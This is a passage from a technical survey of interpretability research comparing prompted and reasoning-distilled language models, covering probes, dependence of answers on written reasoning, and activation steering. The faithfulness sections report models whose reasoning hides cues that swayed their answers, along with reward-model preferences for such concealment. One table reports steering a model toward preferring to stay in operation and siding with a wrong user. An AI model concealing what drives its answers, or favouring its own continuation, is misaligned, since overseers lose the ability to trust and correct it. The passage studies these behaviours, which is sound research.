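If one layer changes an activation by 10 units and another by 15, the second gets about 150 times the weight. The score may therefore depend on only one or two layers at each token.

On mathematics problems, both the score and accuracy were lowest for Qwen3-4B-Base, higher for Qwen3-4B with thinking off, and highest for Qwen3-4B with thinking on. Responses from Qwen3-4B with thinking off were only slightly longer than the base model's, but turning thinking on made them much longer. Furuya and Tanimura treat the score as a sign of internal reasoning.

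The first comparison also involves different weights. The score uses raw distances, so training could raise it just by making all activations larger. The comparison between thinking on and off uses the same weights, but the texts differ in style and length.

Distillation had the opposite effect in another experiment. When Furuya and Tanimura fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on R1's traces and tested it on the same problems, the score fell steadily while accuracy rose slightly. They suggest that memorised patterns replaced some of the internal computation. Because the model could already reason at length and had seen the solutions, we can infer little from this result about distilling a base model. It shows, however, that training on a teacher's long traces does not always raise the score.

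When Furuya and Tanimura compared MATH500 responses of similar length with thinking on, the score still helped to tell correct responses from incorrect ones. They did not compare thinking on and off at matched lengths, which would test the difference between the modes more directly.

### When a probe learns the format

*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) shows that a probe can be perfectly accurate without detecting how a model reasons. The researchers gave Qwen3-14B, with thinking off, 250 problems from each of three data sets meant to test deduction, induction and abduction (choosing the best explanation). A probe identified which type of reasoning a problem was meant to test with 100% accuracy, using the last prompt token's activation at layer 32 of 40.

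But each type came from only one data set, so identifying the type was the same task as identifying the data set. A probe trained to identify the data set also reached 100%. Sahoo and colleagues then used linear regression to remove whatever they could predict from the data set, the number of answer options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5% (chance is 33.3%).

Despite this fall, the probe may have learned more than format. Each type of reasoning has its own data set, so removing linear differences between the data sets also removes any between the types of reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may discard real information. Their steering test used at most 15 problems. Steering in the intended direction corrected 40.0% of the wrong answers and steering in random directions corrected 31.7%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The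 experiment shows that the original probe could not tell reasoning from format, but not whether the model represents the three types of reasoning differently.

A comparison of prompted and distilled reasoning has the same weakness if one kind always comes with longer text, a different template or a more conversational style. The table lists the relevant controls in the main comparisons.

| Comparison | Control for format or length | Remaining problem |
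|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues: long and ordinary chains | None | Long mathematics chains have over six times as many tokens |
| Sun and colleagues: three Llama siblings | Same prompt for all three; free-form test for Instruct only | No test on the distilled model's native traces |
| Zhang and colleagues: chains swapped between models | Same text in different models; fillers of matched length | The probe may read an answer stated in the text |
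| Cheng, Lu and colleagues: R1-Distill with thinking on and off | None | Different styles of text and separate autoencoders |
| Furuya and Tanimura: Qwen3 in its two modes | Matched lengths when predicting correctness | No matched lengths or styles when comparing the modes |

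## How far the final answer depends on the written reasoning

A probe can sometimes read the correct answer from a model's activations before the model has written any reasoning. In those cases, the written steps may add little. To test how much the answer depends on them, researchers make models answer early, damage the written steps, or plant a hint in the prompt and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

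### Confidence after each step

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, used early answers to compare prompted, distilled and RL-trained models. They first let a model reason about a multiple-choice question and give its final answer. Then they went back to the prompt P and restored the reasoning steps r₁ to r_N one at a time. After each step, they told the model to answer immediately and recorded

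cᵢ = p(final answer | P, r₁, …, rᵢ)

where the probabilities of all the options add up to 1. The values c₀ to c_N form the confidence trajectory, and c₀ comes from the prompt alone. This confidence is the probability of one option, not the self-rating behind the confidence direction that affects backtracking.

The table shows two invented trajectories for a four-option question that the model eventually answers with B.

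| Steps restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat: p(B) | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Rising: p(B) | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.96 |

In the flat case, the model would have chosen B without reasoning, and the five steps raise B's probability by only 0.05. In the rising case, the other three options share a probability of 0.85 at the start, so the model would have chosen one of them. B's probability then rises by 0.81, with 0.66 of that coming at the last step.

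Neither shape is conclusive. A model with a flat trajectory may have considered the alternatives and confirmed its first choice. A late jump may only mean that the last step states the answer and the model copies it. Lewis-Lim and colleagues take late jumps as a sign that the model needed the whole chain, but the trajectory alone can't show whether the earlier steps led to the last one.

### How often reasoning changes the answer

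Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested eight models on five groups of questions: commonsense (CSQA), yes-or-no questions that need unstated steps (StrategyQA), stories that require several inferences (MuSR), law-school admission tests (LSAT) and GPQA. The final answer differed from the forced first answer in 65% of cases for distilled models, 25% for instruction-tuned models and 24% for the two models classed as RL-trained, both of which had also trained on written traces.

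The table gives each model's average accuracy in per cent over the nine tasks in these groups.

| Model | Training | Immediate answer | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | instruction tuning | 55.4 | 55.6 |
| Llama-8B-Instruct | instruction tuning | 52.8 | 52.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | instruction tuning | 63.7 | 65.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | distillation | 27.6 | 58.0 |
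| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | distillation | 26.8 | 58.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | distillation | 49.1 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | RL and traces | 62.7 | 76.2 |
| QwQ-32B | RL and traces | 64.4 | 78.1 |

The two smaller distilled models gained about 30 points from reasoning, yet ended only 2 to 6 points above the instruction-tuned models of similar size. The RL-trained models changed their answers as rarely as the instruction-tuned ones but gained about 14 points. Nearly half of that gain came from the LSAT analytical reasoning task, where Qwen3-32B rose from 32% to 89%.

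The trajectories show a similar contrast. They were mostly flat for instruction-tuned models, except on GPQA, but rose for distilled models, often sharply near the end. Qwen3-32B's trajectories were also mostly flat, while QwQ-32B's moved more.

Distilled models may use their written reasoning to reach an answer, whereas prompted models may mostly justify an answer they have already reached. This interpretation assumes that the forced first answer fairly measures what a distilled model can do without reasoning.

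### Whether the forced first answer is a fair baseline

Some of the first answers are suspiciously bad. On CSQA, which has five options, the distilled models scored 19% to 20%, no better than guessing. On StrategyQA they scored 47% to 48%, where guessing gives 50%. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which shares a base model with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, scored 87% on CSQA without reasoning. Distillation probably did not erase that much everyday knowledge, especially since R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 86% on LSAT reading comprehension both before and after reasoning.

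The models' uncertainty also suggests a problem with the format. Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured it with normalised entropy,

H = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ / ln k

where pⱼ is the probability of option j and k is the number of options. A value of 0 means certainty, and 1 means that all options are equally likely. On CSQA, the first answers averaged 0.59 for distilled models and 0.14 for instruction-tuned ones. So the distilled models were much less certain, but not as uncertain as their accuracy would justify. With five options, a value of 0.59 could mean a probability of 0.73 for one option and 0.07 for each of the others. A model that leans this strongly towards one option but is right only a fifth of the time may be favouring a particular letter, whatever the question.

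DeepSeek trained the distilled models to write a trace before answering questions like these, so they have had little training in answering immediately. If the first answer to a five-option question were random, it would differ from the final answer 80% of the time. A high rate of change could therefore come from poor first answers, even if the model could have answered correctly in another way.

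In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's eventual answer from its activations during the trace, using multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge benchmark. Each probe combines activations from all the tokens so far, because a probe on single tokens did little better than chance. In the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill models, the probes predicted the eventual answer better than forced answers did, meaning the answers the models gave when their thinking was cut off. Boppana and colleagues suggest this is because an abrupt cutoff puts small models in an unfamiliar situation.

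Forced answers can therefore understate what a distilled model has already worked out, but some of the distilled models' dependence on their traces seems real. Probe accuracy for the 1.5-billion-parameter model started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. For the 7- to 32-billion-parameter models, it started higher, stayed flat and then rose late. In the full R1 model, by contrast, a probe predicted most MMLU answers almost from the start, though its accuracy grew gradually on the harder GPQA questions. Without probes on the distilled models' instruction-tuned counterparts, the difference between the two kinds of model remains unmeasured.

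### Letting the model finish

Another way to avoid forced answers is to let the model continue on its own. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, cut off Qwen3 responses after each step and had the model complete them 50 times. They measured a step's importance by how much it changed the share of completions that reached the original answer. In one geometry solution, two similar steps began with "Alternatively, maybe". One had no effect, while the other exposed a sign error and raised the share from about 52% to 94%. In Qwen3-1.7B with thinking off, only about 2% of steps clearly changed the share by more than 10 percentage points.

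Qwen3-1.7B was already more likely than not to reach the correct answer from the first step in 24% of responses with thinking off and 61% with thinking on. Du and colleagues conclude that thinking helps mainly because the model has effectively solved more problems before it starts to respond. The measurement doesn't establish this, because each completion from the first step contains a full chain of new reasoning, and a model could succeed every time yet still need to write that reasoning out. Resampling shows whether a particular step mattered, but not whether the model could have reached the answer without writing any steps.

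### Questions where prompted models need their steps

The choice of questions also affects the comparison. Lewis-Lim and colleagues mostly used data sets on which earlier research had found that a chain of thought helps little, so it is unsurprising that instruction-tuned models rarely changed their answers. On grade-school mathematics, a step-by-step prompt greatly improved Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy, so the written steps clearly matter there, even if question-specific directions can replace most of them.

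Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured such dependence in three instruction-tuned models. They changed one step of a correct chain, removed everything after it, and compared the model's preference for the correct answer with its preference after the intact chain:

loss = 100 × (margin with intact chain − margin with damaged chain) / |margin with intact chain|

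The margin is the score of the correct answer minus that of its strongest rival, so a fall from 4 to 1 is a 75% loss. On GSM8K, damaging the chain caused an average loss above 96% for both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-Instruct, an older code model that is not an R1 distillation. On logic problems from the PrOntoQA benchmark, the average loss was 84% for the Llama model but −52.5% for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The negative loss means that damaging the chain increased Gemma's margin, although Gemma solved 99% of these problems. Dependence on the written reasoning therefore varies among prompted models.

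Distilled models also don't always depend heavily on their traces. In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) made three of them skip the thinking block on MATH500, which lowered their scores by about 10 points, compared with about 5 for the full R1. The drop is much smaller than the 30 points in the multiple-choice tests, probably because the models could still write a worked solution after the empty block.

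When these distilled models do write a trace, they use it to produce the final answer. As the model writes the final solution, some attention heads in the middle layers follow the trace from its beginning, often stopping near words such as "wait". Changing the activations of key reasoning tokens could also flip the final answer.

### Planted cues

A chain of thought can influence an answer and still leave out other things that influenced it. Researchers call it faithful if it accurately reports what drove the answer. The usual test measures only part of faithfulness. Researchers ask a question with and without a cue, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D", and keep the cases where the model switches to the suggested option. A second model then judges whether the reasoning acknowledges the cue's influence.

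Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that R1 acknowledged the professor's influence in 59% of such cases, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model. The distilled Llama model with 70 billion parameters did so in 48% of cases and the original Instruct model in almost none. DeepSeek made the distilled model by training that Instruct model to imitate R1's traces, which was enough to produce the behaviour. With a subtler cue, a black square beside the suggested option, the distilled model acknowledged the influence in only 9% of cases, compared with 25% for R1.

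Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested the professor cue and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. The table shows the percentage of switched answers for which the reasoning acknowledged the cue, adjusted for random switches.

| Model | Professor, CSQA | Professor, GPQA | Metadata, CSQA | Metadata, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
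| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42 | 46 | 2 | 0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 34 | 51 | 7 | 0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 33 | 43 | 41 | 17 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40 | 42 | 68 | 44 |
| QwQ-32B | 42 | 41 | 72 | 33 |

The smaller distilled models often acknowledged the professor but almost never the metadata, so they had not learned to report influences in general. The instruction-tuned models rarely acknowledged either.

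Chua and Evans suggest that preference training may discourage such admissions. When they used GPT-4o as a stand-in for a reward model, it usually preferred responses that hid the cue's influence to ones that acknowledged it. R1-Distill models had no preference training, which fits this explanation. But according to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B did have preference training and acknowledged the cues at least as often overall as the R1-Distill models.

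These percentages can be compared only within a single study. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that R1 acknowledged hints in 74.8% of cases, compared with 39% in an earlier test by Anthropic. *Lie to Me* attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

### Influence without acknowledgement

When Lewis-Lim and colleagues combined the two tests, confidence in the suggested answer often rose in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B during reasoning that never acknowledged the cue. In the RL-trained models, confidence was high from the start, even when the reasoning acknowledged the cue. A chain of thought can therefore guide a model towards an answer without mentioning a major cause, and it can also report the cause accurately while having little effect on the answer. Some of the rise in the distilled models may again come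 from their poor forced first answers.

Resampling avoids that problem. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B, with thinking on, 100 moral questions about everyday conflicts. At least one step clearly changed the likely answer in 58% of responses without a cue, but in only 15% of responses with one. A strong cue can therefore largely determine the answer before a thinking model starts to reason.

### Inserting an error

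In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested whether models follow a mistake in their reasoning. They took solutions that had led to the correct answer, changed one step, deleted the rest and had the model continue. The table shows the percentage of continuations that ended in a wrong answer, with the model's original percentage accuracy in brackets. MMLU tests general knowledge, and BBH is a set of harder reasoning tasks.

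| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 3.9 (86.5) | 22.3 (74.8) | 40.9 (57.9) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.4 (55.3) | 62.8 (40.8) | 65.5 (40.1) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1 (38.5) | 2.7 (52.4) | 16.8 (20.2) |

In the two instruction-tuned models, errors spread more on tasks that were harder for the model. The kind of error does not explain this, because the same change, altering a number, led Gemma to a wrong answer in 3.9% of GSM8K solutions but 64.5% of solutions to multi-step arithmetic expressions. The paper's labels probably put the rate for BBH too high. In a random sample, human annotators found that errors had spread in 24% of BBH cases, where the labels gave 44%. That was still more than on MMLU (15%) and GSM8K (none).

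In Jia and Mu's test, early errors did more damage than late ones. Gemma gave a wrong answer after 33.5% of errors placed a quarter of the way through its solutions and 22.5% of those placed three quarters of the way through. Ye and colleagues found the reverse, with damage having the greatest effect 70% to 85% of the way through the chain. Their models had to answer immediately after the damaged step, and a late step may contain almost the whole result. In Jia and Mu's test, the model kept writing after the error, so an early error could affect more steps.

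The distilled model followed errors far less often. Jia and Mu say reinforcement learning taught it to check its work, but DeepSeek trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B only on traces. A simpler possible explanation is that Jia and Mu changed steps in the solution that follows the thinking block, so the model could probably still use its unaltered trace. They also kept only problems that the model had solved in at least four steps after thinking, which left a small and probably easier set on BBH.

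*Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) separates whether a trace's conclusion depends on its earlier steps from whether the final answer depends on the trace. An error placed in the solution, after the trace, does not directly test either dependence. When Phan and colleagues put errors in the trace itself, R1-Distill models still gave the correct answer in more than half the cases, so the final answer does not depend entirely on the trace.

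### Replacing the reasoning with random text

In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest evidence against the idea that distilled models rely more on their reasoning. They replaced either the thinking or the written steps after it with random reasoning and kept everything else fixed. R1 lost at most 1.9% of its accuracy when the thinking was random, but between 8.3% and 72.1%, depending on the task, when the written steps were random. The small loss from random thinking does not show that thinking is useless, because the intact written steps could still supply the answer.

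Fu and colleagues conclude that distilled models have the same weaknesses as ordinary ones, and that reinforcement learning strengthens the link from reasoning to answer. This seems to contradict Lewis-Lim and colleagues' answer-change rates because the tests measure different things. A model that ignores random text and solves the problem again will appear independent of its reasoning, even if it would answer badly when not allowed to write any. Fu and colleagues also count it as a weakness if a biased instruction, such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong option, changes the answer. The answer-change rates do not measure this.

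### From prompt to reasoning to answer

Planted cues and inserted errors each test one kind of failure. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, propose measures that need neither. Information from the prompt P can reach the answer A through the chain of thought C, or directly, because the answer tokens can also attend to the prompt. They list three requirements for faithful reasoning:

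| Requirement | Meaning | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | C alone makes A predictable | Entropy of A given C, computed with a separate model |
| Completeness | Given C, P adds little information about A | Share of the gradient on prompt tokens |
| Necessity | Changing C changes A | Share of the gradient on reasoning tokens |

The gradient measures how strongly a small change to each token's input vector would affect the prediction of the answer. Faithful reasoning should score low on the first two measures and high on the third.

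To check the measures, Jia and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B GPQA questions with hints. When a hint changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and the distilled model in 54.3%. Qwen3-8B also scored higher for faithfulness on all three measures, but with only two models, each measure had a 50% chance of ranking them correctly by luck. The gradient shares may also depend on trace length, because a longer trace has more tokens over which to sum the gradient. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of distillation, because Qwen3-8B learned from a teacher model too.

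An alternative measure of necessity gave the opposite ranking. It hides the reasoning from the answer tokens and calculates how far the answer's probabilities move:

D = Σ p(A | P, C) ln [p(A | P, C) / p(A | P)]

Suppose two models each give their answer a probability of 0.95 after reasoning, and hiding the reasoning lowers this to 0.90 in one and 0.25 in the other. If all other answers are treated as one option, D is about 0.02 for the first model and 1.13 for the second. The second model appears to depend far more on its reasoning, but the cause may be that it answers badly without a reasoning trace, as distilled models did in the forced-answer tests. That would explain why the distilled model had the higher D even though it acknowledged hints less often.

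## Whether the same interventions steer both kinds of model

An intervention that controls a prompted model may not control its distilled counterpart if the distilled model settles on its answer during a long trace, because later steps can undo the effect. Liu and Sreedhar tested this with cognitive biases in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and R1-Distill-Llama-8B in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*.

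### One bias direction in two siblings

Liu and Sreedhar's benchmark has 470 questions on 11 biases, including base-rate neglect (ignoring how common each possibility is) and the conjunction fallacy (rating two things together as more likely than one of them alone). They counted how often a model gave the lure, the wrong answer that the bias makes tempting.

They trained a linear probe to detect the bias just before a model began to respond. They then added the probe's direction v to the activation h throughout the response:

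h′ = h + αv

The vector v has length 1, and the strength α ranged from −5 to +5. On the three kinds of bias to which the models were most vulnerable, the Instruct model's lure rate fell steadily from 69% at α = −5 to 31% at α = +5, and its answers stayed coherent. In the distilled model, Liu and Sreedhar tried steering at four layers, including the one where the probe worked best. The lure rate rose and fell within a 5-point range, although the probe could still detect the bias.

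The distilled model still gave the lure often enough for an intervention to lower the rate. It did so on 25.5% of the 470 questions, compared with 33.2% for Instruct, and it remained highly vulnerable to base-rate neglect and the conjunction fallacy. Olmo 3 would have been a poor choice for this test because its 32-billion-parameter Think model gave the lure on only 0.4% of the questions, or about two, compared with 19.6% for the corresponding Instruct model.

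### Why the distilled model may not respond

The vector may have been too short, because Liu and Sreedhar did not scale it to the size of the activations. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 5 turns an activation of length 10 by 27 degrees, but turns one of length 100 by only 3 degrees. In another test, they steered only the final answer and again saw no effect, but a check on the prompt showed that these vectors hardly changed the model's output probabilities.

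*Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) shows how much steering strength can matter in a distilled model. They steered R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with a vector of length 1 that represents reflection, so negative strengths suppress reflection. The table gives accuracy on MATH500 with a limit of 1,024 tokens.

| Strength α | −100 | −50 | −20 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +20 | +50 | +70 |
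|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 42.6 | 34.8 | 25.8 | 19.2 | 18.2 | 19.0 | 12.6 | 7.0 | 3.8 |

Accuracy rises by about one point at strengths of both −1 and +1, which looks like the irregular pattern in the bias experiment. The steady effect appears only at 20 and above. But strength alone does not explain why the two Llama models differed. They share a base model, so their activations at a given layer are probably similar in size, and a vector of length 5 was enough to steer Instruct. Strength could explain the difference only if the distilled model needs stronger steering, or if the two models were steered at layers with very different activation sizes.

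The trace may also override what the model represents at the start. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses to each prompt in six tests of behaviour. In every test, R1-Distill-Llama-8B's behaviour varied across the ten responses to most prompts. Its choice therefore often depends on what it writes, and a direction taken before the trace may have little to do with that choice.

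The relevant direction may also change during the trace. Liu and Sreedhar found that a linear probe separates biased from unbiased reasoning better at some points in the trace than at others. If the relevant direction has turned by 80 degrees, only 17% of the original steering vector still acts along it (the cosine of 80 degrees). In Qwen3-8B, directions from the end of the prompt did not transfer between thinking and non-thinking modes, though this may be because the modes use different templates.

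Steering with a probe direction could matter too, since a probe can use information that has no effect on behaviour. *CogBias* (2026) studies cognitive biases in two instruction-tuned models of about 70 billion parameters. It uses probes only to measure how well biased and neutral prompts can be separated, and uses differences of means for steering.

Liu and Sreedhar limit their conclusion to the one procedure they tested, and do not rule out that the distilled model would respond to a calibrated vector, a vector that changes during the trace, edits to more layers, sparse-autoencoder features or nonlinear methods. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports the same gap between reading and steering outside distilled models, on medical questions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

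### Behaviours and choices that do steer

Distilled models respond well to vectors for behaviours that occur within the trace. In 2025, Venhoff and colleagues built vectors for backtracking, expressing uncertainty, testing examples and adding knowledge in three R1-Distill models. For each behaviour, they averaged activations over up to ten tokens of the labelled passage, including the token just before it, to capture both the start of the behaviour and the behaviour itself.

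Venhoff and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much adding each vector at each layer would change the model's next-token probabilities, much as in the search for new attention heads. The estimated effect was largest in the middle layers. They ignored early layers where the vectors mostly resembled particular tokens, and chose layer 12 of the Llama model for all four behaviours.

In all three models, adding the vector for backtracking, uncertainty or example testing made that behaviour more frequent on 50 new tasks, and subtracting it made the behaviour less frequent. GPT-4o labelled the behaviours, with some false positives and false negatives. The experiment did not include instruction-tuned models, so it does not show whether they would respond to the same procedure. A backtracking vector taken from Llama's base model affected the distilled model but not the base model, which suggests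 that some directions work only after distillation.

Kortukov and colleagues provide a closer comparison with the bias experiment because they steered R1-Distill-Llama-8B towards particular answers. Some of their questions offer two options, such as a small reward now or a larger one later. Their steering vector was the difference between the mean activations for final answers with and without the behaviour, scaled to the average activation's length. They multiplied this vector by up to 1.5 and added it at layer 15 for every generated token.

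This changed how often the model chose each option, although strong steering also produced answers in the wrong format. So a fixed vector can steer a choice at the end of a long trace, even in the same model that resisted the bias vector. The successful vector was scaled to the activations and came from final answers, not from the end of the prompt, and either difference could explain its success. A preference for one option may also be easier to steer than an error in probabilistic reasoning.

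### Suppressing selected attention heads

Steering can also target individual attention heads. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time*, split traces at blank lines and labelled each step by whether it contained a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". They trained a probe on each head's activations to tell the two kinds of step apart. In R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, steering the 7% of heads with the most accurate probes changed the number of steps that contained such words, while steering the 7% with the least accurate probes barely changed it.

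Their full method, CREST, avoids choosing a strength. For a head with activation x and a direction v of length 1 for the steps with such words, it computes

x′ = ‖x‖ · (x − (x · v)v) / ‖x − (x · v)v‖

This removes the part of x along v and restores the original length. If x is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), removal gives (0, 4) and rescaling gives (0, 5). The size of the edit therefore adjusts to each activation, which avoids one possible problem in the bias experiment.

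On two sets of AIME problems, CREST shortened three R1-Distill models' responses by 15% to 33% without lowering accuracy. It shortened Qwen3-30B's responses by 8.6%. On MATH500, CREST reduced R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's token use from 4,020 to 2,661 and raised its score from 91.6% to 92.4%.

The accuracy gains are less certain than the savings. The largest gain, from 72.5% to 90.0% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, amounts to seven problems on a 40-problem set. The same model's steered score on AIME 2025 is 30.0% in one table and 20.3% in another. Zhang and colleagues used AIME 2022–2024 to choose how many heads to steer and also to test the method. They tested only reasoning models, so the results show that the method works across several families of reasoning models, but not whether it works in instruction-tuned models.

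### A length direction in both kinds of model

Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) steered both kinds of model in *S3-CoT*. They gave a model each GSM8K question twice, once asking for long reasoning and once for short, and took the difference between the mean activations at the last prompt token. The differences for individual questions pointed in nearly the same direction from the middle layers onwards, except in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, where they did so only in the middle layers. They tentatively attribute this exception to the model's extensive further training.

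Moving activations towards the "short" end shortened the reasoning in all four models, but the reasoning models needed edits to more layers. Weak edits had no effect, and strong ones made the models repeat themselves. The table shows the settings Du and colleagues chose and the share of 6,838 questions on which each model gave the same answer at every length.

| Model | Layers edited | Strengths | Same answer at every length |
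|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | −0.1 to −0.3 | 67% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5 | −0.1 to −0.5 | 8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 15 | −0.1 to −0.5 | 83% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 15 | −0.1 to −0.5 | 95% |

The two reasoning models kept their answers more often, perhaps because their long traces contained more unnecessary steps. Better models also give more consistent answers in general, so the difference may not be due to steering.

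Du and colleagues took their direction from the end of the prompt, and it still controlled length in a distilled model, so a long trace does not always override a direction taken before the trace begins. Length may be a special case, because the model can adjust it at every step, whereas a bias may matter at only one point in the argument. The need to edit 15 layers also suggests that a procedure tuned on an instruction-tuned model could be too weak for a distilled one.

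### Examples that dilute a steering vector

Researchers often find examples of behaviours such as reflection by searching traces for words like "wait". Zhuang and colleagues checked 541 such places in traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They cut the trace at each place and had the model continue it ten times. The behaviour reappeared in none of the ten continuations in 54% of cases, and in at least eight of them in only 6.7%. On average, it reappeared in 16.7% of continuations.

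They describe the activation at such a place as

h = zδ + μ + ε

where δ is the direction of the behaviour, μ depends on the problem and ε is noise. The variable z is 1 if the model is committed to the behaviour and 0 otherwise. If z is 1 with probability p, averaging many examples gives pδ plus whatever remains of μ and ε. At an average p of 0.167, the useful part has a sixth of its full length. Keeping only the 36 places with a rate of at least 0.8 raises the average p to about 0.9, which makes the useful part 5.4 times longer, though with fewer examples to average out the noise.

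A vector built from these 36 places raised accuracy on MATH500 to 49.6% with a limit of 1,024 tokens, compared with 42.6% for a vector built from all 541. Five vectors, each built from 36 random places, averaged 42.5%, so the quality of the examples seems to matter. Zhuang and colleagues call the other 93.3% of places unstable, but that label includes places where the model would reflect half the time, which makes the reflection uncertain but not spurious.

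Much of Zhuang and colleagues' gain over no steering probably comes from responses finishing before the token limit. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, their best vector raised accuracy from 60.8% to 78.4% and shortened the average response from 1,547 to 1,008 words. When Zhang and colleagues allowed the same model 32,768 tokens, it scored 84.0% without steering and averaged 5,497 tokens. SEAL, which uses all the keyword matches, raised accuracy from 60.8% to 73.4% under the shorter limit but lowered it from 84.0% to 81.6% under the longer one.

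The vectors also transferred without adjustment to two related models. One was Nemotron, which was trained with RL from the same distilled model. Steering raised its score under the 4,096-token limit from 66.2% to 81.6%, so the RL training apparently preserved the direction.

### Predicting a behaviour before it occurs

Vectors built from finished answers represent a behaviour that is already in the text. Kortukov and colleagues asked whether a model also represents what it is likely to do later. After every sentence of a trace, they sampled several continuations and recorded the fraction that ended in the behaviour. They trained probes to predict this fraction from the activation at the end of the sentence.

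Across four reasoning models and six behaviours, the probes correctly predicted whether the behaviour was more likely than not in 64% to 91% of cases. Probes trained only on final answers did much worse early in the trace and caught up near the end. A vector for recognising a behaviour may therefore work poorly for changing a decision the model has not yet made.

Kortukov and colleagues used the predictions to choose text instead of editing activations. The model wrote ten candidates for each sentence, and the researchers kept the one with the highest or lowest predicted rate. The table gives how often R1-Distill-Llama-8B then showed four of the behaviours, in per cent.

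| Behaviour | Selecting against it | No selection | Selecting for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a smaller, immediate reward | 5.1 | 46.2 | 88.9 |
| Seeking wealth | 15.1 | 43.1 | 81.2 |
| Preferring to stay in operation | 22.6 | 47.0 | 78.1 |
| Siding with a user who was in the wrong | 13.8 | 69.7 | 93.9 |

These changes were about as large as those from the steering vector at strengths that spoiled fewer than 10% of responses, and the text was usually more natural. In gpt-oss-20b, the vector for seeking wealth broke almost every response. Selection raised the rate from 7.7% to 25.3%, but 18% of responses then had the wrong format.

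Selection works partly because it changes the trace, so later steps build on the chosen text. It may also favour sentences that only state a choice. Selection requires the model to write roughly ten times as much text, but choosing between just two candidates had a clear effect.

### Personas for different paragraphs

Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, tried steering different parts of a response in different directions. They defined eight personas, such as a planner, a verifier and an arbiter that commits to an answer. They computed each persona's vector as the difference of means between responses to prompts that encouraged the persona and responses to prompts that discouraged it.

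Herrmann and colleagues then fitted a regression to predict whether an answer was correct from how strongly each paragraph's activations pointed towards each persona. In R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the strongest predictor of a wrong answer was activation along the "monitor" direction at the very end, when the model would normally have finished checking its work. They steered each model using its five strongest paragraph features. The table shows accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 fields.

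| Model | Unsteered (%) | Steered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 63.3 | 64.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 62.3 | 64.5 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 44.4 | 48.8 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 53.0 | 38.5 |

The first two models share a base, and the same recipe, with vectors and paragraphs chosen separately for each, slightly improved both. It greatly harmed Phi-4-reasoning, even though the persona features predicted correctness best in that model, with 81% accuracy. Random directions predicted correctness about as well as the persona features did, so the features' accuracy may have little to do with personas.

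### Steering by words

Prompting is the simplest intervention that works on both kinds of model. Du and colleagues compared a standard prompt with an instruction to reason efficiently. The table shows how this instruction changed the length and accuracy of the responses.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B: length | Accuracy (points) | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B: length | Accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −63% | −3.7 | −70% | −9.0 |
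| MATH | −46% | −2.7 | −25% | −2.0 |
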